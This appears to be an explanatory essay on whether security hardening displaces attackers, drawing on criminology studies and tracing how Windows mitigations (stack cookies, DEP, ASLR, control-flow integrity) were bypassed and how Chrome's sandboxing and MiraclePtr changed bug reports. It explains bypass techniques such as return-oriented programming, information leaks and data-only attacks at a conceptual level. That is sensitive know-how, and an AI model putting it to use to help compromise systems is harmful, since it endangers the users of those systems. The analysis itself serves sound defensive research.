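# Whether hardening pushes attackers toward new kinds of attack, in software and in AI systems

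## What displacement means and how to recognise it

Displacement happens when offenders change their method, target, place or time because a preventive measure has blocked what they did before. Criminologists have studied it since at least the 1970s, mostly in burglary, robbery and car theft, because it affects whether prevention is worth funding. If every burglar who finds a locked window breaks into the next house instead, the lock protects its owner but doesn't reduce the number of burglaries in the town.

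The same worry arises in computer security. Software makers harden their products by adding defences that make attacks harder, and attackers adapt. Some may invent a kind of attack that nobody has recorded, for which the defender has neither a test nor a defence. Developers of AI models likewise add safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, to stop a model from causing or assisting harm, and they want to know whether the remaining failures will resemble those they have already recorded. It is hard to establish whether hardening leads to new kinds of attack, because several ordinary processes produce the same patterns in the data.

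### The parts of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use against a system. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name, then copies in whatever a visitor types without checking the length. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to control the system or gain access to it. Here it would be an overlong name whose extra characters overwrite the part of memory that determines what the program does next.

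An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of weakness. One class is the buffer overflow, in which input such as an overlong name runs past the end of the buffer, the space the program set aside for it. Another is command injection, in which a web page pastes a visitor's text into an operating system command and the visitor slips in a command of their own.

Several classes of bug cause memory corruption, in which a program's memory changes in ways its programmers never intended. This happens in an overflow, or when a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. A logic bug is a flaw in what the programmers told the program to do, and it is there even when the program handles memory correctly. For example, a web shop might check that a customer has logged in before it displays an invoice, but never check whose invoice it is, so any customer can read everyone's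 invoices.

A mitigation leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to exploit. For example, many programs put a random value, called a canary, just after a buffer and check it before using the memory beyond it. An input too long for the buffer overwrites the canary, so the program halts when it checks. The program still doesn't check the input's length, but an input that used to give an attacker control now only causes a crash.

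Layered defences force attackers to build an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that each cross one protective boundary. A browser typically runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised program can reach. Someone attacking through a web page therefore needs one exploit to take over the process that draws the page and another to escape the sandbox.

### What a blocked attacker can do

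When a vendor adds canaries throughout its software, attackers who have relied on buffer overflows have five options, most of which have a parallel in ordinary crime. Several of the parallels below come from *Displacement* (1994), a review of 55 studies by Hesseling, a researcher at the Dutch justice ministry.

- Spend more on the same class. They search longer, for the rarer overflow that jumps over the canary.
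- Use a new technique on the same class. After 1,300 London post offices put screens between cashier and customer, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Robbers went on threatening cashiers, now with firearms at the screen, and failed attempts went up.
- Switch to another known class, such as command injection, which canaries do nothing to stop. When German banks tightened their security, robbers took to masks, firearms and hostages, none of which they had to invent.
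- Move to a softer target, one with fewer defences that serves as well. England required steering locks on new cars from January 1971. Thefts of new cars dropped to a third of their former share, while the risk to older cars without locks almost doubled.
- Stop. Among imprisoned burglars who remembered failing to complete a break-in, 43% said that they went elsewhere and 41% that they gave up, for the time being or for good.

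Displacement occurs when an attacker changes technique, class of attack or target. An attacker who puts more resources into the same kind of attack, or gives up, has not been displaced, and a defender should be content with either outcome. Attackers also combine these responses. Hesseling points out that a burglar may change neighbourhood, tactics and hours at once, in which case the whole change cannot be captured with a single measurement.

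Criminologists usually divide displacement into five forms, following a scheme that Thomas Reppetto published in 1976 and that Andresen (2010) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Displacement*. Offenders may move to another area (territorial displacement), act at another time (temporal), choose a different victim in the same area (target), commit the same crime by a different method (tactical), or switch to another type of crime (functional), as when a car thief turns to armed robbery.

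The scheme fits software only roughly. Attackers gain little by changing the time of an attack, because a stack canary works at all hours; Andresen makes the same point about locks. On the internet, a change of area is hard to distinguish from a change of target, because every machine is equally near. Reppetto's tactical form covers both a new technique within one class and a move to a different class, which a software defender needs to keep separate.

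Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added a sixth form, perpetrator displacement, in which one offender drops out and another takes their place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource centre for police, does not count this as displacement because it holds that the word should cover only changes offenders make in order to keep offending. The stricter usage suits software better, because if a new criminal group that prefers password theft arrives, the mix of attacks changes even though nobody has changed method.

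### Four grades of novelty

People call an attack novel for at least four reasons, and only one of them would support the concern that hardening leads to previously unrecorded kinds of attack.

The most common kind of new attack uses a new bug, such as one more overflow in an image decoder that has already had a dozen. Next is a new component, where attackers find a familiar kind of flaw in a part of the system they had previously left alone, such as the code that reads fonts. A new technique is a different way to get from a familiar kind of flaw to control of the machine, often devised to get around a mitigation. A new class is a kind of weakness that no catalogue had yet described. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, arguably qualify as a new class. Modern processors work ahead by guessing what a program will do next, and the discarded work left traces from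 which an attacker could reconstruct secrets.

Most announcements of novel attacks concern a new bug, component or technique rather than a new class of attack. The term zero-day adds to the confusion because it refers to a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is public. Such a bug is new by definition, but its class may be decades old.

Displacement and novelty can also occur without each other. Attackers who switch from overflows to command injection have moved, but to a class of attack defenders already know. Spectre was new, but it came from researchers, not from attackers whom a defence had shut out. Showing that hardening pushed attackers to a new kind of attack therefore requires evidence that the class was new and that the defence caused the move. Whether a class is new depends on how finely attacks are divided. If the only classes are memory corruption and logic bugs,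 almost nothing counts as new, while a very fine list puts every clever technique in its own class. Anyone who claims that a class is new should therefore say which catalogue they are using and its date.

### Three ways to be misled

A change in one kind of bug's share of the total is easily mistaken for a change in attackers' behaviour. In an invented example, people find 80 memory bugs and 20 logic bugs in a product in one year. Its developers then rewrite the riskiest parts in a programming language that prevents most memory bugs, and the next year people find 20 of each. Logic bugs have risen from 20% to 50% of the total, although their number is unchanged and no attacker has switched to them. This is a composition effect, a rise in one class's share caused only by another class shrinking. Android's bug counts since its developers adopted memory-safe languages are hard to interpret for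 the same reason.

The remedy is to compare counts. Suppose logic bugs had risen from 20 to 35 while memory bugs fell from 80 to 20. If nothing else was reducing logic bugs, displacement could account for at most 15 of the 60 lost memory bugs, or a quarter, and the true figure could be lower because something else may have raised the logic count. A flat count doesn't prove that nobody moved, either. If the developers also began reviewing their login and permission code that year, and this alone would have cut logic bugs from 20 to 10, a count of 20 would hide ten extra bugs. The proper comparison is with the same year without the hardening, which nobody can observe. Learning about attackers also requires counting only the bugs they used, since those that a vendor's own staff find and fix reflect the supply of flaws.

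Detection bias is the second problem. Defenders count only the attacks that somebody noticed, so yearly totals of zero-days leave out those that went undetected. If hardening drives away careless attackers and leaves those who hide well, the recorded number of attacks falls further than the true number. New classes of attack are likely to be undercounted the most, since few detectors look for what nobody has described.

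Bias can also make displacement appear where none has occurred. Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) described "spurious displacement", which comes from a change in the authorities' behaviour rather than the offenders'. Agencies with an interest in steady crime figures may respond to a fall in one offence by enforcing the law on others more strictly. Security researchers could unintentionally create the same illusion by looking for, and finding, logic bugs once memory bugs become scarce.

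Even complete displacement can go unnoticed if it is spread thinly. Andresen imagines a city of nine neighbourhoods in which the central one has, say, ten crimes a month and each of the others has five. A prevention scheme halves crime in the centre, but the five missing crimes move to five different surrounding neighbourhoods, raising each from five to six. If crimes are independent, a count that averages five typically varies by about two from month to month, so no test would flag a rise of one. Attackers who left one class of attack and spread themselves over a dozen others would be just as hard to detect.

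Other changes that happen at the same time can also be mistaken for displacement. A study of foot patrols in St. Louis, summarised by Hesseling, found that burglary rose for a while in the surrounding areas. The researcher attributed the general rise in crime there to new houses and shopping centres, which had given burglars more to steal. Several things usually change at once in software too. A new phone model, for example, brings new hardware, features and mitigations together.

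Those who adopt a defence early may also have differed from everyone else beforehand, and that difference can look like protection for some and displacement onto the rest. Gabor studied a scheme in Nepean, Ontario, in which residents engraved an identification number on their belongings and put up a warning sticker. Before the scheme, the homes that later joined suffered 1.65 burglaries per 1,000 dwellings each quarter, against 3.64 for the homes that never joined. Over eighteen months of the scheme, burglars hit none of the participating homes and made 34 break-ins at the others.

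### What criminologists found when they measured it

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the most cited attempt to measure displacement across many schemes. It reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to change the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's character. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes the method. The review included only English-language publications that reported original research with some quantitative measure of crime, and it excluded schemes that consisted of targeted police tactics. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 examined side effects in some way. These yielded 574 separate examinations, since one study might look at neighbouring streets, other hours and other crimes. For each examination, two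 reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or with its opposite.

Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement, and occurs when a defence also reduces crimes it was not aimed at. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), traced it to two processes. Offenders do not know how far the new risk extends, and they come to think that the rewards are no longer worth the trouble. In one of Hesseling's cases, a bus company in northern England put live or dummy cameras on five buses, with publicity and school visits, and vandalism fell across its whole fleet of 80. Most children either believed that nearly all the buses had cameras or could not tell which ones did.

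The breakdown by form, as it stands in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, covers 572 of the 574 examinations:

| Form | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
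| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Researchers found displacement in about a quarter of the cases where they looked for it, and diffusion about as often. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare spatial displacement with the gain from the scheme, the displacement was smaller on average.

Other reviews report higher rates of displacement, largely because they count it differently. Hesseling found some displacement in 33 of his 55 studies, or 60%, though in none was it complete. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a summary of studies published up to March 2021 by the British research centre CREST, found it in 38 of 69, or 55%. Both counted a study if it showed any sign of displacement, so a study that looked for it five or six times had five or six chances to be counted. Guerette and Bowers counted each examination separately. CREST also found diffusion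 in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, a rate high enough to suggest that researchers mostly measure diffusion when they have already seen it. For larger areas, the meta-analyses in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) found no significant overall displacement or diffusion.

These figures are less reliable than their number suggests. The Center itself says many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support a confident finding, and displaced offenders may have moved to places without data or to offences that people seldom report. Andresen expects the measurements to underestimate displacement for a similar reason.

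The tactical row matters most for software, but it rests on little evidence. Eleven cases in 49 would be compatible with a true rate between roughly 13% and 36% even if the 49 were independent, which they are not. The row also doesn't distinguish methods that were new to the burglar from methods that nobody had used before. The cases CREST describes are two burglary prevention schemes, which used measures such as stronger doors, and one case in which pirates changed their tactics after ships were better protected.

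Criminologists find that most offenders stay close to what they already know how to do. They learn their skills from associates and experience, and the less a new target or tactic resembles the old one, the less likely they are to try it, at least in the near term. The Center makes an exception for highly motivated offenders, especially career criminals, who may take the time to learn new skills. People who write exploits for a living belong with these exceptions, so the burglary figures may understate how often they move to new targets or tactics. But the tendency to stay close to familiar skills suggests that most of their moves will be small, to a neighbouring component or a known class of attack.

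## Windows: code reuse after non-executable memory

Microsoft has spent more than twenty years adding mitigations against memory corruption to Windows, and attackers have found a way around nearly every one. Each mitigation blocked one step between a bug and control of the machine, so attackers who wanted to keep using memory bugs had to replace that step. If exploit writers stay close to the skills they already have, as most burglars do, the replacements should mostly be variations on published methods. Publication dates settle much of this, because a technique published before a defence existed cannot be a product of that defence.

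### Injected code and stack cookies

The oldest way to exploit a memory error is to run code that the attacker supplies. A program keeps many of its buffers on the stack, a region of memory that also holds each function's return address. This address tells the program where to continue when the function ends. The attacker sends an input that contains machine instructions and is long enough to overwrite the return address with the location of those instructions. When the function ends, the program jumps to them. The Morris worm of November 1988 exploited a memory error among other flaws, and public step-by-step accounts of the technique followed from 1995, according to *Memory Errors*, a history of these bugs and the defences against them by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues.

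Stack cookies, also called canaries, protect the return address. Researchers announced the first such system, StackGuard, in December 1997, and Microsoft's compiler adds an equivalent check called /GS. These checks don't catch writes that miss the cookie. Microsoft's *Software defense mitigating stack corruption vulnerabilities* (2013) lists two kinds: writes aimed at one chosen address, and underruns, in which data runs backwards from the start of the buffer.

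David Litchfield found another gap. Windows also kept pointers to error-handling code on the stack, and an overflow could replace one of them. When the cookie check failed and the program began to clean up, it jumped to the attacker's code. Microsoft closed this gap in the first service pack for Windows Vista with a design proposed in 2006 by Matt Miller, who later analysed exploitation data for the company.

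Attackers also moved to the heap, where a program stores data that must outlive a single function. The first heap overflow on record dates from January 1998, a month after the StackGuard announcement. Early heap attacks overwrote neighbouring data, and later ones corrupted the heap's own bookkeeping. Microsoft added cookies and consistency checks to the heap in 2004 and strengthened them in Vista. Georgia Tech slides on the history of Windows mitigations list use-after-free attacks next, in which the attacker puts their own data into memory that the program has released but still uses.

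Moving from stack overflows to use-after-free is a change of attack class. *Exploitation Advancements* (Adams, 2015), a review by the security firm NCC Group, describes this move as the path of least resistance. Where stack cookies make a stack overflow difficult or impossible to exploit, attackers spend their time on heap overflows, use-after-free and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. All of these are forms of memory corruption, which Windows attackers kept using for reasons explained in the Android section.

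### Non-executable memory and code reuse

Data Execution Prevention (DEP) blocks the last step of the original attack. The processor marks each block of memory as holding either data or code, and the program crashes if it tries to run instructions from a data block. Alexander Peslyak, who publishes as Solar Designer, released a patch that did this for the Linux stack in 1997. The PaX project extended the idea to all of a program's data in 2000, and Microsoft brought it to Windows in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. An attacker can still overwrite a return address to choose where the program goes next, but can no longer make it run code they have injected.

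Attackers responded by using code that was already in memory. In a return-into-libc attack, the attacker replaces the return address with the address of a library function, such as one that runs operating system commands, and puts the function's inputs beside it on the stack. Peslyak described this attack himself a few months after releasing the patch it defeats. Others then used a library call to make the attacker's data executable, so injected code could run again.

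Return-oriented programming (ROP) reuses much smaller pieces of code than return-into-libc, which worked poorly on 64-bit processors because they pass a function's inputs in registers instead of on the stack. In 2005 Sebastian Krahmer showed that an attacker could reuse short snippets from inside functions, and in 2007 Hovav Shacham turned the idea into a general method. Each snippet, called a gadget, is a few instructions ending in a return. The attacker fills the stack with a list of gadget addresses, and every return sends the program to the next address on the list. A large library contains enough gadgets to carry out any computation. Practitioners had the idea before academics did. A timeline in slides from the security conference NDSS (2024) lists Krahmer's work first and labels Shacham's paper "ROP reaches academia!"

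*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, concludes that no policy can stop an attack once it is running the program's own code, because a program must be able to run that code. It also notes that DEP never fully covered browsers. A browser compiles the scripts on web pages into machine code while it runs, so some of its memory is briefly both writable and executable.

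### Randomised addresses and leaks

ROP requires the attacker to know the address of each gadget. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads a program's code, libraries, stack and heap at random positions, so addresses that work on the attacker's machine will probably crash the victim's program. The PaX project released the first version in July 2001, and Windows has had it since Vista, which went on sale in January 2007.

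At first attackers kept the same targets and looked for components that had not been randomised. When Alin Rad Pop examined popular Windows applications in June 2010, only Google Chrome and Adobe Flash Player used ASLR in full, while Adobe Reader, Firefox and iTunes did not. WeLiveSecurity's *Windows exploitation in 2013* (2014) recounts that Microsoft had built one Office library without randomisation, and that attackers took gadgets from it until the company fixed it in December 2013. On Linux, where the main program often stayed at a fixed address, researchers estimated that an attack combining ROP with leftover addresses would work on 95.6% of 32-bit programs and 61.8% of 64-bit ones.

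Even when everything is randomised, attackers can still use information leaks, in which a bug reveals the contents of memory. Common forms of ASLR move each library as a single block, so the distances within it stay fixed and one leaked address reveals every other address in that library. A 2002 article published under the name Tyler Durden showed how to turn certain buffer overflows into such leaks. Szekeres and colleagues argue that an attacker can turn any memory corruption error into an information leak, and they list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that beat both DEP and ASLR by combining a leak with ROP.

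Five of those six exploits used a script that ran on the victim's machine, and the sixth attacked a file server. An attacker who targets a server has to get the leaked address back over the network before finishing the exploit. Browsers, PDF readers and office programs run scripts supplied by whoever wrote the page or document, and such a script can read the leaked address and use it immediately to finish the exploit. ASLR therefore protected servers better than browsers.

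Adams found in 2015 that almost every major memory exploit relied on a leak. Some attackers could get one by triggering the original bug repeatedly, while others needed a second bug, the beginning of an exploit chain. He also describes how MemoryProtector, which Microsoft added to Internet Explorer in 2014 to hamper use-after-free attacks, became a source of leaks. In 2015, researchers at the Zero Day Initiative and Google's Project Zero showed two ways to use it to defeat ASLR. When Adams wrote his review, Microsoft had decided that the protection was worth the weakness.

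### Control-flow integrity and data-only attacks

With a leak and a set of gadgets, an attacker can still divert the program to any instruction. Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts those diversions. Before the program jumps to an address it has read from memory, it checks that the original code could legitimately have jumped there. Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed the idea in 2005. Microsoft's version, Control Flow Guard, was already on Adams's 2015 list of defences that attackers routinely bypassed or avoided.

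Many deployed versions of control-flow integrity (CFI) accept the start of any function as a legitimate destination. Attackers therefore can't jump into the middle of a function for a gadget, but they can still call whole functions, much as in return-into-libc. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, in *SoK*, a more recent survey of memory defences, say that such checks drove attackers towards reusing whole functions. Their software represents an attack as a network of steps, deletes the steps that a given defence blocks, and works out which outcomes an attacker can still reach. Non-executable memory on its own leaves all six outcomes reachable, from leaking data to running arbitrary code, while Intel's hardware support for CFI, which also protects return addresses, leaves four.

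An attacker can also change the data a program acts on without redirecting its jumps. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether the user is an administrator. If an overflow flips it from false to true, the program performs privileged operations along a path its programmers wrote, so a check on jumps does not detect the attack. These data-only attacks need a variable whose value matters, and the attacker usually has to find a new one for each program. Shuo Chen and colleagues showed in 2005 that such attacks were practical against real software, and Hong Hu and colleagues later showed that, in some real programs, corrupting data alone was enough to perform arbitrary computation. The section on Apple's memory tagging describes an example from 2026.

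### Which came first

Set beside the Windows release dates, most of the bypasses are older than the defences they defeated.

| Technique | Public description | Windows defence it gets around | Defence in Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-into-libc | 1997 | DEP | 2004 |
| Borrowed snippets, then ROP | 2005 and 2007 | DEP | 2004 |
| Information leaks | 2002 | ASLR | 2007 |
| Data-only attacks | 2005 | Control Flow Guard | by 2015 |

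Return-oriented programming (ROP) is the exception, because it came after DEP reached Windows in 2004. Krahmer published his code-snippet technique in 2005, and Shacham published the general method in 2007. But ROP extended a technique that dated from 1997, and it was partly a response to a change in processors unrelated to security.

The experimental versions of these defences did prompt people to invent new techniques. Return-into-libc followed the first non-executable stack by a few months, and the first published attack on PaX's randomisation came in December 2001, five months after its release. But the inventors were mostly researchers working in public on Unix systems, years before Microsoft gave Windows attackers a reason to use such techniques. Adams writes that with many waves of mitigations, exploit writers "immediately knew how to overcome the defences" without any new research,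 and that methods once thought advanced soon became routine.

The need to keep programs fast helps explain why attackers usually had another technique close at hand. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slow a program by more than about 10% rarely gain wide adoption. SoftBound, a research system that checks every use of a pointer against the bounds of its data, stops overflows completely but slows programs by 67% on average. Vendors chose faster mitigations that each blocked one narrow step of an attack, leaving similar steps available to attackers.

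The public record only shows when people published a technique, however. Adams saw malware in 2015 that used techniques nobody had shown publicly, so some attackers were ahead of the published research. A few attacks may also have been a new kind of attack rather than just a new technique. For example, programmers had long thought that a null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an empty address, could only cause a crash. In 2008 Mark Dowd used one to take control of Adobe Flash Player. Van der Veen and colleagues found that attackers rarely did the same, because each such exploit had to be tailored to one application.

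Row hammering is more plausibly a new class of attack. Reading certain rows of a memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and in 2015 researchers used this to escape Chrome's sandbox. The fault lies in the physics of the chip, so no software patch removes it. Adams suspected that the turn to such obscure methods might be a sign that defences were starting to work. If he was right, hardening did contribute to a new class of attack, though researchers were the ones who demonstrated it. Another such method infers addresses from tiny differences in timing, but Adams noted that exploit writers were not using it, because ordinary leaks were far easier to find.

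### How many flaws attackers exploited

Microsoft's fullest figures on this cover remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts those in Microsoft's products from 2006 to 2013 for which the company knew of an exploit, and sorts them by when the first exploit appeared. The 2010 figure for zero-days below is the total minus the other two groups.

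| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after it | 42 | 6 |
| Later | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

The share of zero-days in the total rose from 24% to 65%, but only because the other groups shrank much faster. The number of zero-days fell by four.

Microsoft first credits mitigations such as DEP and ASLR for the decline, but it also mentions faster installation of updates and a growing market in exclusive exploits. The table suggests that updates mattered a good deal. Of the 50 exploited flaws that disappeared, 46 were ones that attackers had first used after a patch was out, when a prompt update protects the victim. Mitigations make a bug harder to exploit both before and after a patch, so if they had caused most of the decline, zero-days should have fallen further. But people who develop zero-days tend to have more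 money and skill, and may have spent the extra money and effort needed to get past the mitigations. Some zero-days also go unseen. Microsoft looked at 16 exploited flaws from January 2012 to February 2014 and found that 9 had first appeared in attacks on specific victims, which fewer people are in a position to notice.

Van der Veen and colleagues saw no such fall, but their data end in 2010, the year of Microsoft's peak. In a public archive of exploit code, they found that memory exploits kept increasing after 2007 even as reports of memory vulnerabilities declined. They thought the numbers would probably have been worse without mitigations, but could not tell whether mitigations had reduced them.

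Their data also show a shift from buffer overflows to web flaws, which DEP probably did not cause. In 2005, the year after DEP reached Windows, exploits for web flaws such as SQL injection, in which a visitor's text alters a database command, overtook those for buffer overflows. But reports of web flaws had begun to surge in 2003, before DEP. Their explanation for the surge is hurried web development and how little skill these attacks require.

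PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports that Miller told the BlueHat IL conference in February 2019 that Microsoft was fixing more vulnerabilities every year, while the number that attackers exploited had fallen steadily since 2010. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that exploits had become uncommon in the 30 days after a patch unless the flaw was already a zero-day.

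Duo's *Being on the Latest Windows Version Can Thwart Zero Days* describes another of Miller's analyses, which covered Windows zero-days that attackers used between 2015 and 2019. Only about 40% of them worked against the newest version of Windows. Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version* adds that mitigations accounted for about 66%, which must mean 66% of the failures, since the figures would otherwise add up to more than 100%. On that reading, mitigations in the newest version stopped about 40% of all the exploits. Part of that share may come from attackers who had no need to beat the newest version because their victims ran older ones, rather than from attackers who couldn't beat it.

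### Which flaws they exploited

Stack overflows, which cookies were meant to stop, went out of use. A news report reproduced in the vulnerability database Vulners quotes Miller as saying that Microsoft saw no stack corruption exploits in 2014. He credited both mitigations and the company's programme for writing safer code, and said that attackers had turned to use-after-free bugs and relied heavily on ROP. Microsoft's *Software defense mitigating heap corruption vulnerabilities* (2013) described heap corruption, in which it included use-after-free, as the most common type of vulnerability in the company's security updates. By the time of Miller's 2019 talk, use-after-free and heap corruption were the most common flaws that attackers exploited within 30 days of a patch.

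This is displacement between vulnerability classes, probably the clearest case in the Windows record, but the total number of exploited flaws was falling at the same time. Attackers who moved to use-after-free replaced only some of the flaws they could no longer exploit. Miller observed that most vulnerability classes from twenty years earlier were still around, and his example of a new one was the family that includes Spectre and Meltdown.

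The same talk is often quoted for its finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each year are memory safety errors. Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) concluded that the problem was getting worse as the company's code base grew. The 70% is a share of the bugs people found, most of which nobody exploited. DEP, ASLR and stack cookies don't remove bugs, so the share would have stayed high even if they had stopped every attack.

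### What an exploit costs

Mark Dowd, who had exploited the Flash bug and by then headed Azimuth Security, made the economic case for mitigations at a 2017 Kaspersky Lab conference covered by the security news site Threatpost. He argued that useful bugs had become harder to find and that one was seldom enough. He estimated that in the early 2000s an attacker could finish an exploit for Internet Explorer 6 or 7 within a week. For Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 8, the attacker had to corrupt data to force a leak, get past Control Flow Guard and the heap defences, and then escape a sandbox, usually with further bugs. He put the development time for browser exploits at about two to four weeks. He also said that mitigations had nearly eliminated exploits against Microsoft's servers, which fits the difficulty of getting a leaked address back over a network.

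These are one expert's estimates, but they agree with Microsoft's counts. Needing two to four weeks instead of one is a serious problem for a criminal who wants to exploit a patched bug before everyone updates, but a well-funded group with a particular victim in mind can tolerate the delay. The exploits that disappeared after 2010 were mainly the kind that target patched bugs, and most of the zero-days remained.

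Dowd thought that, of the defences, sandboxes had added the most to development time. He expected memory exploits to become data-only attacks, which Chen and colleagues had described twelve years earlier. He also expected other attackers to turn to easier targets, such as internet-connected household devices with none of these protections. Miller reported in 2019 that criminals were relying more on phishing, fake technical support and malicious documents, none of which requires a memory bug.

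## Web browsers: from the page renderer to the components around it

Dowd's view that sandboxes had done the most to slow attackers down applies above all to web browsers, which constantly run code written by strangers. A page can contain images, fonts, video and scripts chosen by whoever runs the site, and a flaw in the code that handles any of them may let that person break in. Browser makers now assume that attackers will keep finding such flaws, so they design the browser so that one flaw is seldom enough for an attack to succeed.

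### How a browser divides its work

Chrome, Firefox and Safari each run as several processes with different privileges. Renderer processes draw pages and run scripts inside a sandbox, with hardly any access to the rest of the computer. A GPU process handles graphics and needs wider access because it has to use the chip maker's driver. The browser process coordinates the others. It holds the user's cookies and profile, and it can do almost anything the user can. When a renderer needs something it can't reach, it sends a request to a more privileged process through inter-process communication (IPC). The receiving process is supposed to check every message as if an attacker had written it.

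An attacker usually needs two flaws, one to take over the renderer and one to escape the sandbox. Google (2022) explains that the renderer flaw is often easier to exploit, because a script on the page can arrange the renderer's memory to suit the exploit. To escape the sandbox, the attacker can then use a flaw in the operating system, reached through the few interfaces the sandbox leaves open, or a flaw in a more privileged part of the browser, reached through crafted messages. In a sample of 100 serious Chrome bugs, Google found more in the browser process than in the renderer, but thought the browser-process bugs were harder to exploit because the attacker has less control over memory there.

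Some parts of the browser are less isolated than others. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set what the company pays outsiders for reporting bugs, treat control of the GPU process on Android as a full sandbox escape, because that process isn't sandboxed there. Mouse clicks and key presses also create a weak point, since they go straight to the browser process, which has the most privileges. A page's script can't produce real ones, but the page can persuade a visitor to make them. A flaw in the code that handles clicks may then let the attacker corrupt the browser process without first taking over a renderer.

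### Ten years of bug reports

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Taxonomizing the Low-Level Attack Surface of Modern Web Browsers*, collected 4,099 security reports on Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025. They left out Safari because Apple does not publish descriptions of its bugs. They used a language model to pick out the 2,233 reports that described memory corruption and to identify the kind of input that triggered each bug, then sorted the bugs by that input. One of the researchers checked 100 of the model's answers and agreed with all of them, so the error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

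| Input that triggers the bug | Reports | Share that corrupt a high-privilege process or the operating system's core |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (HTML, PDF) | 1,051 | 14% |
| Scripts | 371 | 0% |
| Messages to more privileged code | 358 | 61% |
| User interface (clicks, keys) | 283 | 99% |
| Binary data (images, fonts, video, network packets) | 170 | 15% |

Reports about binary data fell from 68 in 2016 to single digits after 2018, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the retirement of Adobe Flash and to better automated testing of the libraries that read such files. Chrome's user-interface reports rose from 2 in 2016 to 112 in 2022, then dropped to 47, 22 and 7 in the next three years. Reports about messages rose from 3 in 2016 to a peak of 93 in 2023. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attack targets are moving from low-privilege to high-privilege code.

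That conclusion goes further than the data, because these are reported bugs, and most reported bugs are never used in an attack. Several things other than hardening also affect where researchers look, and so what they report. Of the 59 reports in the decade about shaders (small programs that web pages send to the graphics chip), 33 came in 2024, mostly from one academic project that had built a new testing tool. WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a page, went from single digits a year to 37 reports in 2024, after browsers had added a set of new features to it. Rewards also affect where researchers look, and Google offers up to $250,000 for a working escape from the sandbox and up to $55,000 for taking over a renderer.

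The rise in reports about messages also comes partly from how that class is defined. Of its 358 reports, 207 concern messages between the browser's own processes, 78 concern requests to the operating system, and 73 concern escapes from a further sandbox that Chrome puts around its JavaScript engine, inside the renderer. Each new boundary, such as that inner sandbox, gives researchers a new kind of bug to report, even if no attacker has changed methods.

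The study also cannot show a move from memory bugs to logic bugs, because it excludes logic bugs. Reports that did not describe memory corruption made up 46% of the original collection.

### MiraclePtr and the bugs that stopped counting

Zheng and colleagues credit the sharp drop in user-interface reports to MiraclePtr, Google's mitigation for use-after-free bugs. In these bugs, a program keeps using memory it has released, through a leftover pointer (a stored address). About 90% of Chrome's user-interface reports were for bugs of this type.

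MiraclePtr delays the reuse of that memory. Google's engineers replaced more than 15,000 ordinary pointers in Chrome's code with a special kind, and each block of memory carries a hidden count of how many of these pointers still refer to it. When the program releases a block whose count is above zero, the memory manager overwrites the contents with a fixed pattern and doesn't reuse the block until the count reaches zero. The attacker can't get their data into the space, and a program that follows the old pointer will probably crash.

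Google turned on MiraclePtr in the browser process on Windows and Android in June 2022, and extended it to every process except renderers on those systems that September. It turned it on for the other desktop systems in June 2023. MiraclePtr protects only certain pointers, so it doesn't stop every use-after-free. Google (2024) found that it had neutralised 57% of 168 reported use-after-frees in the protected processes. It increased the browser process's memory use by 5.5–8% on desktop computers.

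The bug stays in the code, however, as Google intended. Google's *MiraclePtr One Pager* (2021) described the aim as turning use-after-frees from security bugs into crashes or memory leaks that do not threaten security. The number of security bugs was therefore bound to fall once Google trusted the mitigation enough to stop counting the use-after-frees it covered as security bugs.

It did so in stages. At MiraclePtr's launch, Google said it would ignore the protection when setting a bug's severity and reward. An early edition of Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, the rules of the open-source project behind Chrome, gave the same instruction and added that protected bugs might later stop counting as security issues. From Chrome 115, in mid-2023, protected bugs counted as "highly mitigated" and earned smaller rewards. On Google's published scale, such a bug earns $1,000–2,000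 if it corrupts memory in an unsandboxed process, compared with up to $25,000 for a basic report of an unmitigated one. According to the current edition of Chromium's guidelines, protected bugs have not counted as security issues since Chrome 128, released in August 2024.

| Year | Chrome user-interface reports | Treatment of a bug that MiraclePtr covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 112 | Ordinary security bug, full reward |
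| 2023 | 47 | Lower reward from mid-year |
| 2024 | 22 | One severity level lower, then not a security bug from August |
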